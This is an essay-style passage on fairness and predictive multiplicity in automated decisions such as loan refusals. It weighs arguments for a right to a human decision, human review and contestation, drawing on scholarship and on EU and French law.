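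Inferring a pattern from one case is just as hard. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, points out that a customer refused on a bank's website cannot see whether the bank also refuses a disproportionate share of women. Yet under European law, someone who alleges indirect discrimination is expected to show that a seemingly neutral rule affects a protected group disproportionately.

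Auditors can also miss the pattern if they pool results across positions. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained four million job applications that a single vendor, pymetrics, had scored from applicants' performance in online games. Overall, its models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.90. American regulators start to ask questions when the ratio falls below 0.8. When the researchers examined each position separately, about one in ten had a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant disparity against Black applicants.

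### What a human is supposed to add

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, read two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice as linking human intervention to fairness. In a judgment on the automated screening of airline passengers' records, the Court required governments to give the officials who review each case "clear and precise rules" so that they would respect privacy, data protection and non-discrimination. The scholars read the other judgment, on the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, as requiring a human's part in a decision to be significant and capable of changing the outcome if the process is to stay fair.

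The literature gives three reasons for expecting a human to make decisions fairer. A person may notice biased outputs. A person or organisation can also be held liable, which software can't. Finally, a person can respond to circumstances. For example, a teacher who talks to a failing pupil may learn of an undiagnosed learning disability and allow more time, whereas a program would only record the marks.

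The first two reasons don't depend on the decision-subject taking part. A reviewer could check outputs for bias, and a court could fine the company, without hearing from the applicant. Only the third has much to do with the applicant's agency. The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, gives less weight to agency. Corrêa and her co-authors observe that its article on human oversight describes the purpose as preventing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and, unlike the 2019 ethics guidelines, does not mention autonomy.

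The third reason also conflicts most with comparative fairness. Corrêa and colleagues describe fairness as equal treatment under consistent standards, and empathy as something different that can lead to a fairer result. However, empathy can also lead to inconsistent results.

### When an exception is unfair to somebody else

Suppose 100 applicants each score 18 because they missed one payment while in hospital. Twenty of them ask for human review, and the reviewer approves 15. Before the reviews, the lender treated all 100 alike, though arguably badly. Now 15 have loans and 85 people with the same history do not.

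The reviews have created an inequality on a comparative view of fairness, but on a non-comparative view they have given 15 more people what they should have had all along. Refusing everyone for consistency would help none of the 85, so the exceptions are hard to see as a mistake. But some kinds of people appeal more readily than others, and if the 15 are mostly the better educated, the exceptions have introduced a bias that the formula didn't have.

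Defenders of individual judgement can reply that these applicants were never like people who forgot to pay, and that the formula treated the two groups alike because it had no field for the reason. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach make a general argument of this kind in *Proceed with Caution*. They hold that algorithmic systems left to themselves can't be procedurally just where social injustice is built into people's circumstances, because the systems' model of which cases are relevantly similar isn't nuanced enough. That explains why the lender should treat the 15 differently from forgetful borrowers, but not why it should treat them differently from the other 85. To treat the 85 the same way, the lender would have to turn the reviewer's reason into a rule and ask everyone with a missed payment what had happened. A successful challenge would then also improve how the lender treats people who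 never made one.

Reviewers also differ from each other. If one approves three-quarters of the hospital cases and a colleague approves a quarter, an applicant's chances depend on who reviews the case. *(De)Noise* (2024) tested several ways to make human decision-makers more consistent with each other. Every method that significantly improved both accuracy and consistency used an algorithm, either openly or in the background. Human reviewers brought in to correct a machine may therefore need a machine's help to decide consistently.

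Human involvement does not necessarily remove bias. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that in the 1980s used a program built on its staff's earlier admissions decisions. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because the staff had. Returning the files to the same staff would have kept the same bias, but spread it over many people's judgements and made it harder to find.

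Clear rules for reviewers, which the Court asked for in the passenger case, reduce this variation. But reviewers are there to respond to circumstances nobody foresaw, and every added rule leaves them less room to do so.

### Two models and 80 people

A system is robust if it keeps performing well when conditions change. A single decision, such as a loan refusal, can also be called robust if it would have been the same had the lender trained its model on a slightly different sample of past borrowers. A system can be robust as a whole even if some of its decisions are not, because of predictive multiplicity, in which equally accurate models give conflicting predictions about the same person.

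Suppose a lender trains two models and tests both on 1,000 past applicants. Each is wrong about 150 of them, so they are equally accurate, and they share 110 of those errors. Because there are only two possible predictions, the models agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

(150 − 110) + (150 − 110) = 80

So the choice of model makes no difference to the lender's overall accuracy but determines the outcome for 80 people. Even the random seed, the number that sets a computer's random choices during training, can change a prediction, as *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found in medicine. The paper also explains why better models leave less room for this. Two models with 150 errors each could disagree about as many as 300 people if they shared no errors, but two with 20 errors each could disagree about 40 at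 most.

How bad the problem is in practice depends on how much the models' predictions overlap. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that arbitrariness may be far less severe than worst-case analysis suggests, even when many equally good models exist, because their predictions largely coincide. In the example, the figure is 80 rather than 300.

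In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how much comparably accurate models disagree about each person. Their conflict ratio is the share of these models that disagree with the majority. If three of ten models would refuse an applicant, the ratio is 0.3, and the maximum is 0.5. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give information on accuracy regarding "specific persons". The researchers suggest that a provider could meet this requirement by giving the system's users a tool that calculates the ratio for every affected individual, although they acknowledge that this goes beyond what the Act currently requires of those users.

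Finding the competing models takes some care. In one experiment, the researchers constructed data in which the outcome of half the cases was a coin flip. They badly underestimated how much models conflict when they trained 10,000 on the same sample, but came close to the true level with 200 trained on varied samples. A lender that only changed the random seed could therefore report too few disputed cases. It is also possible to overestimate the conflict. The experiments counted any model within ten percentage points of the best one's accuracy as comparable, and a lender could fairly object that a model ten points less accurate is not its equal.

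In the example, each model is wrong about half of the 80 people on whom the models disagree, and about 110 (12%) of the 920 on whom they agree. Sending the 80 disputed files, 8% of the total, to a reviewer would be sensible and feasible, but even a perfect reviewer would catch only 40 of the 150 errors made by the model in use. Both models make the other 110 errors, which probably include the one caused by the false record of a missed payment, because both models read that record.

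### Do the 80 have a complaint?

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that a single lender does not wrong an applicant in the 80 whom its model refuses and the other model would have approved. The refusal was not lawless, because the model applied a rule. It could be arbitrary only in the sense that it served the lender's own aims poorly. But lenders do not owe it to applicants to pursue profit efficiently, so a refusal that loses the lender money is not an injustice to the applicant. In this case the lender had no better model, so it did not choose badly.

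Creel and Hellman allow exceptions, such as racial discrimination or a breach of an employer's announced criteria. They also limit the argument to fields without specific criteria. That limit matters a great deal for public bodies, because a claimant who meets the statutory conditions for a benefit can object that the statute doesn't make entitlement depend on a random seed.

Even against a private lender, the argument seems to leave out one complaint. An applicant can object that the lender had no reason to prefer the model that rejected her, and that it refused to take a second look when doing so would have cost little. She can say this without claiming that the lender should have made more money. Freiesleben and colleagues go further and count conflicting predictions as possible grounds for reversing a decision.

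Creel and Hellman think arbitrary decisions matter more when a whole sector relies on the same system. A person whom one lender refuses for no good reason can go to another, but if all lenders use the same model, she will be refused everywhere. Excluding someone from something as important as credit or work needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule can't provide one. They propose making decisions less uniform, for instance by picking at random among equally good models for each decision. If five lenders each tossed a coin between the two models above, the chance that all five would refuse her would fall from certainty to 1 in 32. This would spread the errors among more people without reducing them, since someone whom the first model would approve and the second refuse would go from certain approval everywhere to the same 1-in-32 risk.

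Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that uniformity excludes more people. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without, whether the employers share one ranking or use 90 different ones. A candidate whom the first employer passes over may be at the top of the list when the second one chooses. This reply is good where the number of places is fixed, but weaker for loans. They grant that more people would succeed under varied systems if every firm took anyone above a fixed cut-off, and a lender with a cut-off of 20 does roughly that.

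They also consider whether a single system leaves people with too little agency, and find reasons on both sides. With varied systems, an applicant can learn from one rejection and do better at the next firm, but this most helps people with the means to send many applications. A single system could base its decisions on things people can change, such as their education. That would give some rejected applicants recourse, but it would do little for an applicant with a false record, who has nothing to improve and would be rejected everywhere until somebody corrected the record.

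In the pymetrics data, the vendor's models rejected 4% of people who applied for ten positions every time, which is more than chance would produce. Bommasani and colleagues then ran a sample of applicants through 495 of the models, and even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. But applicants would have needed to submit about 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models had judged independently. The average applicant submitted 1.24 applications to the vendor's clients.

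It is less clear that the shared vendor causes the extra rejections. The researchers compare their data with an experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms and found that rejections followed the pattern expected by chance. However, Kline and colleagues deliberately made their applicants about equally appealing, so there was little reason for any of them to be rejected everywhere. Real applicants differ, and some may be unsuited to every job they try for. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) gives the example of would-be lawyers who have not passed the bar exam. The vendor's data show that rejections cluster on the same people, but not how many of those rejections were mistakes.

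A further drawback of randomisation is that people subject to automated decisions strongly dislike deliberate randomness in them, according to *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025). This is understandable, because an applicant who is refused at random is given no reason they could contest. However, the lender's existing model also depends partly on chance, because it was trained with a random seed, and the lender has applied the result of that single draw ever since.

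### Deferring to a more accurate machine

If a lender's model errs on 150 of 1,000 applicants and its loan officers, working alone, err on 200, relying on the officers leads to 50 more mistakes. Those mistakes affect people with plans of their own, so respect for applicants' agency would be an odd reason to accept them.

People can also exercise agency by deferring. A patient who knows how reliable a program is and lets it read her scan has made a decision about her own life. But an official who defers to a program about someone else's life owes that person reasons they could accept. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2017) applies this standard to automated decisions. "It makes fewer mistakes than we do" is often such a reason.

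A machine can be accurate about the wrong thing. Washington, D.C., rated its teachers partly on their pupils' test scores. *What can agents reasonably endorse* explains that many pupils in the poorest part of the city were hungry, ill or homeless, which lowered their scores regardless of who taught them. A school could therefore learn little about a teacher from a model that predicted those scores very accurately. According to Frohnapfel and colleagues, the European Commission made a similar distinction when it requested technical standards for the AI Act. It defined accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task for which it was designed, and warned against confusing this with statistical accuracy.

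Even when a model predicts the right target, its accuracy is measured across groups, so it can still be wrong about an individual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a predicted 70% risk of reoffending can be accurate if seven in ten people who receive it reoffend, even if the person in question never does. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish a decision that is right given the recorded features from one that is right about the person. In their example, a professor accuses a student of cheating based on her submitted text, and she produces earlier drafts and the file's version history. Even a good track record for the detection software has no bearing on this evidence, which the software never received.

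This suggests that a reviewer should defer to a more accurate model only when both have the same information. A reviewer who sees only the applicant's income and missed payment, and weighs them differently from the model, will probably make the decision worse, and deferring deprives the applicant of nothing she was owed. But the reviewer should still read her bank statement, because the model's average accuracy does not show whether it is right about her. The fact that she missed the payment while in hospital is harder to handle. The reviewer should consider it because the model lacked it, but somebody still has to judge how relevant it is to future repayment, and people may do that badly.

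### Which conflicts agency can settle

A view that puts agency first requires the lender to let the applicant prove that a record is false, and then to correct it, however accurate the lender's model is and however well it does on group fairness tests. Correcting the record is consistent with treating like cases alike, because that means applying the rule to what is true of each person. The same view requires the lender to consider relevant facts missing from its data, at least when the stakes are high enough to justify the expense.

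Agency gives much less guidance when there are agents on both sides. The 15 applicants who won their reviews and the 85 who were left without a loan all have plans, and all could explain what happened in hospital. Ranking agency above consistency therefore favours the 15 only if the agency of the 85 is ignored. Agency also doesn't settle which of the two group tests to use. A good borrower in group B has a strong interest in not facing four times the risk of a wrong refusal. But if the lender evened out that risk by lowering the cut-off for group B alone, an applicant in group A could ask why the same score no longer led to the same decision.

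For the 80 disputed applicants, the view supports conflicting conclusions. One fixed model makes it easier for an applicant to plan, because she can learn what it will decide and work around it, but if it wrongly refuses her, which she can't know before applying, she is better off if the next lender uses a different model.

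## The case for and against a right to a human decision

An applicant who wants a person involved in her loan decision may be asking for any of three rights. A right to a human decision lets software advise the lender but requires an officer to decide every application. A right to human review lets software refuse her but requires a person to re-examine the refusal if she asks. A right to contest requires the lender to consider her objection and reverse the refusal if it was wrong, whether a person or software made the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR mentions all three within a few lines, which may be why people often treat them as one.

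A right to have a human make every decision costs far more than a right to human review on request. If a lender receives 10,000 applications a week and an officer needs 20 minutes for each file, deciding them all by hand takes about 3,333 hours, the work of 83 full-time officers. If the lender refuses 4,000 applicants and 3% of them ask for a review, the reviews take 40 hours, which one officer can manage. A right to contest could cost even less than review if software corrects the simple errors, or more if the lender has to exchange arguments with everyone who objects.

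The right to a human decision and the right to contest also help different people. Catherine Taylor lost a job because of another woman's drug charge, and she also failed an automated background check for federal housing assistance. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) retells the data scientist Cathy O'Neil's account, in which the mistake was discovered only because "one conscientious human being" looked into the result. Taylor was lucky to get that official, because a right to a human decision would have given her an official, though not necessarily a conscientious one. A right to contest would have obliged the agency to address her evidence.

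People choose the data and the cut-off for every automated system, so none is free of human involvement. Huq therefore thinks claims to a human decision are better understood as claims about when a person takes part.

### Judging the particular case

In the loan example, the formula deducts four points from everyone with a missed payment. This seems to violate an ideal of individual justice that *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) discusses. The ideal requires an official to assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve this ideal. A statistical model can't, because it relies entirely on earlier cases.

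If individual justice only required a decision-maker to take in facts that nobody had foreseen, software could provide it. The formula has no field for a payment missed because the applicant was in hospital, whereas an officer can hear about it. But a language model can now read the applicant's letter, ask her questions and take account of the answers.

So the objection must be that the software would still treat the applicant as an instance of a pattern. Loan officers do this too. An officer who thinks a stay in hospital is no sign of carelessness presumably bases that view on other people who have been in hospital. Unlike the software, though, an officer may be able to decide that the usual pattern is irrelevant to this applicant, and to answer to her for that decision. This changes how the lender treats her, but it doesn't necessarily make the lender better at predicting who will repay.

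Binns accepts that individual justice has to coexist with consistency and non-discrimination, and warns that giving human judgment to some people's cases but not others' would create a further inequity. The 15 hospital patients who won their reviews and the 80 who never asked for one are an example of this inequity.

*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) argues that people have a right to be an exception to such rules, because an applicant may pass under one lender's rule and fail under another's. It presents this right as part of closing a gap left by laws written with human decision-makers in mind. The right doesn't obviously require a human decision. For example, a lender could ask for more information before refusing an applicant on whom equally good models disagree.

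### Judges who could be defendants

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, begin by setting aside a common argument for keeping humans involved, that people catch disastrous errors which machines miss. They found this argument plausible when they wrote but expected it to weaken as the technology improved, and their own argument does not depend on outcomes.

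1. In a democracy, people govern themselves as equals.
2. Anyone who makes decisions about others should therefore be exposed to the same kind of decision, so that the two could in principle change places.
3. A person who is exposed in this way judges with the thought that it could have been them, and this makes the judgment a form of self-rule.
4. A machine can't be put on trial or sent to prison, so it can't judge in this way, however accurate it is.

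Their main example is the criminal jury, whose members could one day be defendants themselves. They admit that juries weren't created for this reason, but they think it explains some of the jury's core features and is among the best reasons for keeping juries. They write that robot judges will be acceptable when there are robot defendants.

In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that changing places is a formal ideal that serves other ends, and that machine judges might achieve those ends by different means. For example, one reason to make legislators live under their own laws is that they might otherwise write harsh laws for everybody else. This reason doesn't apply to a machine, which has no friends to protect and can't benefit from an exemption. Being able to change places could therefore be a pointless requirement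 for machine judges even if it is necessary for human ones.

Whether the reply succeeds depends on what the exposure is for. If its purpose is to prevent self-serving or careless judgments, a well-tested machine might do better than a jury. If fellow citizens should judge a person because only an equal may condemn someone, a machine cannot replace them. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson seem to hold the second view, which is hard to prove to someone who doesn't already share it.

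Human judges also pose a difficulty for the argument. A prosperous judge could legally be charged with shoplifting but has little reason to expect it. If the legal possibility is enough, it is unclear why it would make anyone judge more humbly, but many human judges would not qualify if they had to face a realistic risk of being charged. The argument is weaker still outside criminal law, because few people think of a credit decision as an act of self-government, even though a loan officer may well apply for a loan too.

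### Mercy

In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) connect role reversal with mercy, drawing on ideas about punishment from Anaximander, Aristotle and Seneca. They hold that someone who can imagine being on trial is better able to show mercy. They also hold that a humane legal system needs mercy and that nobody could automate mercy, even in principle.

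UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an account of a February 2026 lecture by Brennan-Marquez, gives the reason. Justice concerns what people deserve, whereas mercy is by definition undeserved, and legal rules cannot fully explain it. If a rule halved the usual sentence for every first offender over 70, a 71-year-old first offender would be entitled to the reduction, so it wouldn't be mercy. A program that halved one sentence in 50 at random wouldn't be merciful either, because no one would have chosen to spare anybody. The account concludes only that mercy will be "far harder to automate", a weaker claim than the 2023 article's and easier to defend.

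Mercy gives less support to an individual right than it first appears to. If mercy is undeserved, nobody can demand it, so a defendant can't complain that a court wronged him by failing to show it. The argument is better read as a reason for a legal system to keep somebody who has the power to be merciful, though that person needn't make the original decision. Heads of state grant pardons after a conviction, and a bank manager can write off a fee that software correctly charged. One risk of such powers is that people may be more inclined to spare those who remind them of themselves.

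### Somebody who answers for the decision

Software can't lose its job or feel ashamed of a mistake. *Should we ban automated decisions?* (Adams-Prassl, 2025) names two of the aims behind Article 22, which are to protect people's capacity to influence decisions and to stop decision-makers from abdicating responsibility. The argument is that a lender can't blame the computer if an officer has to sign each refusal.

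But *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that requiring human oversight can let public agencies and the companies that sell to them escape accountability for the harm that algorithms cause. Suppose an agency buys a faulty fraud detector and has a caseworker confirm every accusation. When the accusations turn out to be false, the vendor can say that its product only gave advice, and the agency can discipline the caseworker. The paper proposes institutional oversight instead, which would make the agency itself accountable for using the tool.

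A law can make the lender liable for every wrongful refusal without saying who or what must decide. This seems a better way to secure responsibility than requiring a human decision. An applicant may still want a person who will speak to her and defend the decision as their own, which a fine for the company doesn't provide. But the lender could employ such people to deal with objections without having them decide 10,000 applications a week.

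### Huq's alternative: a well-calibrated machine

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, takes seriously the feeling that machines are taking away people's control over their lives, but doubts that a right to a human decision is the correct response. In 2018, under pressure from the community, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and went back to human judgment, which found them at a far lower rate.

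Huq examines four possible justifications for the right and concludes that none supports it in general.

- **Accuracy.** The concern is that machines make more mistakes across the population. In Flint they made fewer, so this ground can't support a right that applies everywhere.
- **The interests of the person concerned.** She may want to take part in the decision and to offer reasons. A clerk who works through benefit forms doesn't necessarily give her a chance to do either.
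- **The way the machine decides.** It may fail to give reasons or to treat her as an individual. Huq answers that human and machine decisions are less distinct than they appear, and that human minds are opaque too.
- **Effects on society.** Automation may shift power towards those who own the machines. But if one applicant insists on a human, the bank still owns the model.

Huq also finds little evidence of why European lawmakers wanted the right. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave explained an earlier version of the right as a response to the danger that automation would diminish people's role in shaping important decisions. Huq calls this a tautology, because it doesn't explain what is better about a human decision.

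Huq disagrees with Brennan-Marquez and Henderson less than it appears. Huq is concerned with state decisions that are numerous enough, and have enough past data, for a machine to make useful predictions. These include welfare claims, bail and sentencing, but exclude many of the matters that now go to trial. Huq would also keep machines out of decisions that involve ethical or morally charged judgments, and out of those where there is nothing suitable to predict. For example, if no measurable quantity tracks how well employees do their jobs, an employer should not have a machine evaluate them.

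That exception for moral judgments could be very large. A model may be able to estimate the chance that a defendant will miss a court date, but it can't show how high that chance must be to justify jailing someone who hasn't been convicted. Huq could answer that people should set the threshold in advance and let the machine apply it. That wouldn't satisfy a judge who thinks a particular defendant's sick child should count for something.

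Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one. People could enforce it in court, and it would include protections for due process, privacy and equality. The proposal is broader than the statistical test of calibration that its name suggests. It needs to be, because calibration does not help the applicant whose record shows somebody else's missed payment. The due-process protections might help her, but only if they let her see the record and object to it. In that case, Huq's proposal already includes something like a right to contest.

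### A duty to automate

Other writers go further and would replace human deciders. Jotwell, a journal of short reviews of legal scholarship, reports that automation and standardisation have become an ideal for many legal scholars. In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) defend a version of this ideal with the same kind of theory that earlier supported a right to challenge. They argue that if freedom and equality mean that nobody dominates or ranks above anyone else, removing officials' discretion should make people freer and more equal. They see government by automated systems as a more complete form of the rule of law. Their argument is stronger against officials who do favours for friends than against the people who choose the system's rules.

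In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) finds it paradoxical that laws insist more strongly on human involvement when more depends on a decision, even in fields where machines perform better. Hundreds of bills and orders restrict AI, but hardly any require its use. Wherever automation outperforms humans, Lobel would give people a right to demand it and decision-makers a duty to provide it. In some circumstances, she would also have the law forbid human intervention.

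To find out where, Lobel would compare people and machines on six points: how well each now achieves the desired result, how many people it can serve, how easily others can understand its decisions, how easily others can detect its failures, how much it is likely to improve, and how well liability rules work for it. Lobel complains that critics usually list the machine's faults without asking whether people share them, and attributes this partly to a preference for whatever already exists and to people's inflated view of their own abilities. In experiments, patients have been willing to accept worse health care to have a human make the decision.

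Aviation already has the kind of rule Lobel wants. Aircraft may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on. No one suggests that this takes a right away from passengers. But everybody on board agrees about what the autopilot should achieve, whereas a lender and a borrower may want different things from a credit model. Lobel's test refers to desired outcomes, so somebody has to decide whose desired outcomes to use.

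Some of the evidence is also weaker than Lobel suggests. She writes that programs like COMPAS reduce racial bias overall, but the dispute over COMPAS is partly about which measure of bias is right. She also cites a study by Amit Haim in which algorithmic tools improved the work of child welfare caseworkers and lowered the risk of invasive investigations. The caseworkers made those decisions with a tool's help, so the study supports giving caseworkers the tool more than it supports replacing them with it.

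Lobel's proposal is strongest where the law has already settled what people should get. Several American states let people with old criminal records clear them, and Lobel supports Colleen Chien's argument that the state should use automation to do this instead of leaving the burden on them. A right to review is useless to somebody who never learned that she could apply. An automatic process would clear her record without an application, and it is hard to see what she would gain from an official's involvement.

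Nothing in this case for automation is an argument against a right to contest decisions. One of the six comparisons concerns how easily people can detect failures, and applicants who can object will report some that the lender would otherwise miss.

### Human attention as a privilege

Even if machines made better decisions, the people who buy and build them might not want to be subject to those decisions. In *Analog Privilege* (2024), Lévesque uses the title phrase to mean the unearned ability to bypass AI and be treated personally by humans instead. Lévesque cites an account of predictive software in child welfare services that flags poor families who seek publicly funded mental health care as possibly mistreating their children. Families who can pay a private therapist to treat the same conditions don't appear in the data. Lévesque also describes how governments and prominent social media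 users escape the crude automated moderation that applies to everyone else, and how wealthy litigants hire lawyers while others make do with software.

Avoiding a machine isn't always a privilege. Lévesque distinguishes systems that benefit people from systems that harm them. The powerful can choose to join a beneficial system, such as a fast lane for pre-approved travellers at a border, and can stay out of a harmful one. The vulnerable are shut out of beneficial systems and can't avoid harmful ones. A right to a human decision would therefore help poorer people only with harmful systems, and Lobel would say that lawmakers often mistake useful systems for harmful ones.

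The inequality is a reason to extend human attention to everyone, but whether a right does so depends on its form. If a person decides every case, rich and poor applicants both get human attention, though the person may have very little time for each. If a person reviews cases only on request, the lender saves money, but the benefits go to those who know how to ask, which is the inequity that Binns warns of. A lender could reduce this inequity by automatically sending some cases to a reviewer, such as all refusals close to the cut-off.

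Contracts could turn even a universal right into a privilege. If a bank charged half a percentage point less interest to customers who gave up any claim to human involvement, people with little money would accept the discount, and the rest would pay to keep the right. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) opposes letting such contracts spread automated adjudication, arguing that no one should induce vulnerable people to give up basic rights, even if a utilitarian calculation predicts that they would be "better off".

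Lobel could object that if the machine is more accurate, the bank is paying its customers to accept a better decision. That is a fair objection to banning customers from waiving the right to have a human make the first decision, because the ban would make loans more expensive for the people least able to afford them. But it doesn't justify letting customers waive the right to contest a decision. Few customers will ever use that right, so waiving it saves each of them very little, and a customer who has waived it can't challenge a decision based on an error in her record.

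### Kaminski and Urban's right to contest

Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue in *The Right to Contest AI* that American law should give individuals a right to contest decisions made by AI. They model this right on due process, the principle that the state must follow a fair procedure before it takes something important from a person. Huq describes the core of due process as notice and some kind of hearing. Kaminski and Urban would also adapt due process to private companies, and to decisions that companies make very quickly and in enormous numbers.

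Recent American proposals had mostly relied on regulating whole systems, through audits and assessments of their likely impact. Kaminski and Urban want an individual right alongside such regulation. Audits can reveal disparities between groups, as in the COMPAS dispute, but are very unlikely to turn up a false record about one applicant, which an individual challenge could expose.

Lawmakers then have to decide how much detail to write into the right. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) describes Kaminski and Urban's distinction between a contestation rule and a contestation standard. With a rule, legislators or regulators fix the details in advance, such as what notice people receive and how long they have to complain. With a standard, the law establishes only that people may contest a decision and leaves the procedure to others, possibly the company that made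 it. Lawmakers must also decide whether to provide only a procedure or also give people substantive grounds on which to win. Applied to loans, these two choices produce four kinds of law.

| | Procedure only | Procedure and grounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule** | The lender must answer an objection within 30 days. | The lender must answer within 30 days and reverse any refusal that relied on another person's record. |
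| **Standard** | The lender must let applicants contest a refusal. | The lender must let applicants contest a refusal that relied on inaccurate or irrelevant data. |

If the law sets no grounds for a challenge, a lender could comply by replying on the 29th day that it had considered the objection and stood by its decision. Grounds give the applicant something to prove and a court something to enforce. The choice between rules and standards is harder. A deadline is easy to check and doesn't depend on the lender's goodwill, but a list of permitted objections may omit a payment missed while the applicant was in hospital. A vague standard could cover that case, if someone other than the lender decides what counts as irrelevant. A law can use both rules and standards, and fixed deadlines with open-ended grounds would probably serve applicants best.

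Kaminski and Urban studied existing dispute procedures, including those for credit card charges and for copyright complaints against online material. Like the loan rules in the table, these show that a right to contest needn't depend on who made the decision, though it can still include human review. According to *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice*, their article supports the view that a good procedure includes notice, an explanation, an opportunity for human review and a way to correct the outcome. The 2025 article would also make the system's operator prove that the decision was fair, instead of making the applicant prove it was unfair. This is reasonable for facts about the model, which only the lender can examine, but the lender can't be expected to prove anything about a hospital stay it doesn't know about.

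### Humans before, after and above the loop

Adams-Prassl, a law professor at Oxford, doubts that a general right to a human decision should exist. *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026) considers the motives for the right, from ensuring accurate decisions to protecting dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". Adams-Prassl argues that the law should stop protecting human decisions as such and foster human agency by other means.

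Part of the reasoning, according to the 2025 outline, is that one provision covers fields as different as consumer credit, health care, public services and employment. Any single rule for all of them will so be too abstract to apply consistently, too detailed to make sense everywhere, or both. Courts and regulators in different EU countries have contradicted each other even about when a decision counts as solely automated. Adams-Prassl traces the problem to lawmakers who misunderstood the technical research on humans in the loop, which in his view doesn't support an outright ban on automated decisions. Adding a person can even make matters worse. Crootof, Kaminski and Price describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they assume that joining humans and machines will combine their strengths, although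 it may combine their weaknesses.

Adams-Prassl would replace the general right with human involvement at three other points. Before the loop, the people a system will affect would help shape it. After the loop, they could challenge individual decisions. Above the loop, someone would regularly review the effects of the whole system. Adams-Prassl and colleagues had already applied this scheme to employment in *Regulating algorithmic management* (2023). Workers would be informed and have a say before their employer introduced a system, get a meaningful review of the system's decisions about them, and be protected by impact assessments.

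For example, the parts could work together at a warehouse that wants software to assign shifts. Before the warehouse starts using it, the workers point out that the software ignores school hours. Later, one of them challenges a penalty for an absence she had reported to her manager. A yearly review then finds that part-time staff get most of the night shifts. A human who approved each shift individually might have missed all three problems.

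However, the failure of Article 22 doesn't show that a right to a human decision is a bad idea. If courts can't agree on when it applies, it may have failed because of its drafting, and a clearer version might do better. Adams-Prassl would drop the general right but keep it for decisions where there is a specific reason for it. The 2023 scheme would ban fully automated dismissals, and the EU's directive on platform work now requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Dismissals are a plausible place to start because they often involve an accusation, the worker's livelihood depends on them, and an employer makes far fewer of them than a bank makes credit decisions.

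### If the machine is more accurate

In the earlier comparison, a lender's officers made 50 more mistakes per 1,000 applicants than its model did. In such a case, accuracy is a reason against a human decision, and anyone who still wants one needs another reason strong enough to justify the extra mistakes.

A person might be entitled to choose the worse decision-maker for herself. A patient who prefers a doctor to a more accurate program mostly bears the consequences herself, and Lobel's view that she is irrational is no reason to overrule her. A loan applicant who insists on a human loan officer passes part of the cost to the lender, and so to other borrowers. A defendant who insists on a human judge may put a future victim at risk. The case for letting individuals opt out is therefore weakest for decisions meant to protect someone else.

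Individual justice is still a reason to hear the applicant, because a low average error doesn't show that the model is right about her. But it doesn't require an officer to decide all 1,000 applications. The model can decide first, and a reviewer can then look at the cases in which somebody has something to add. The demand for a responsible party also remains, and making the lender liable can meet it. The argument from mercy doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, because there is no correct amount of mercy to predict, but it requires only that a person can soften decisions after the model has made them.

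Only the argument about changing places supports having a human make the first decision even when the human is worse than the machine. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson designed it to do so. In criminal trials, if juries had the officers' error rate and a machine had the model's, keeping juries would mean 50 more wrong verdicts in every thousand, and some of those would send innocent people to prison. An innocent prisoner might not think self-government worth a wrongful conviction. One compromise would be to let the machine block a conviction but never impose one. Only fellow citizens could then convict a defendant, and the machine would prevent some of their wrongful convictions, though more guilty people would go free.

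The right to contest withstands criticism better than the other two rights, but it becomes harder to administer as systems become more accurate. Suppose a lender's system refuses 1,000 applicants, and half of those wrongly refused object, along with 5% of those rightly refused. If 200 refusals are wrong, the lender receives 100 justified objections and 40 unjustified ones, so 71% have merit. If a better system makes only 20 wrong refusals, the lender receives 10 justified objections and 49 unjustified ones, so only 17% have merit. A reviewer who finds that five out of six objections are baseless may stop reading them carefully. The lender can reduce that risk by asking for documents at the start and letting software check simple corrections. Abolishing the procedure would save little, since the lender now has 59 objections to handle instead of 140, and it would leave the ten people with justified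 objections no other way to get the loan.

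## The right in European Union law

European Union law has restricted automated decisions since 1995, and the idea came from France. The French data protection act of January 1978 barred courts from basing any judgment of a person's conduct on an automated profile. Public bodies and companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. The act also gave people a right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind any automated processing whose results were used against them. That right applied even when a machine had not decided alone, so in this respect it was wider than the current right in Article 22.

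### The reasons lawmakers gave

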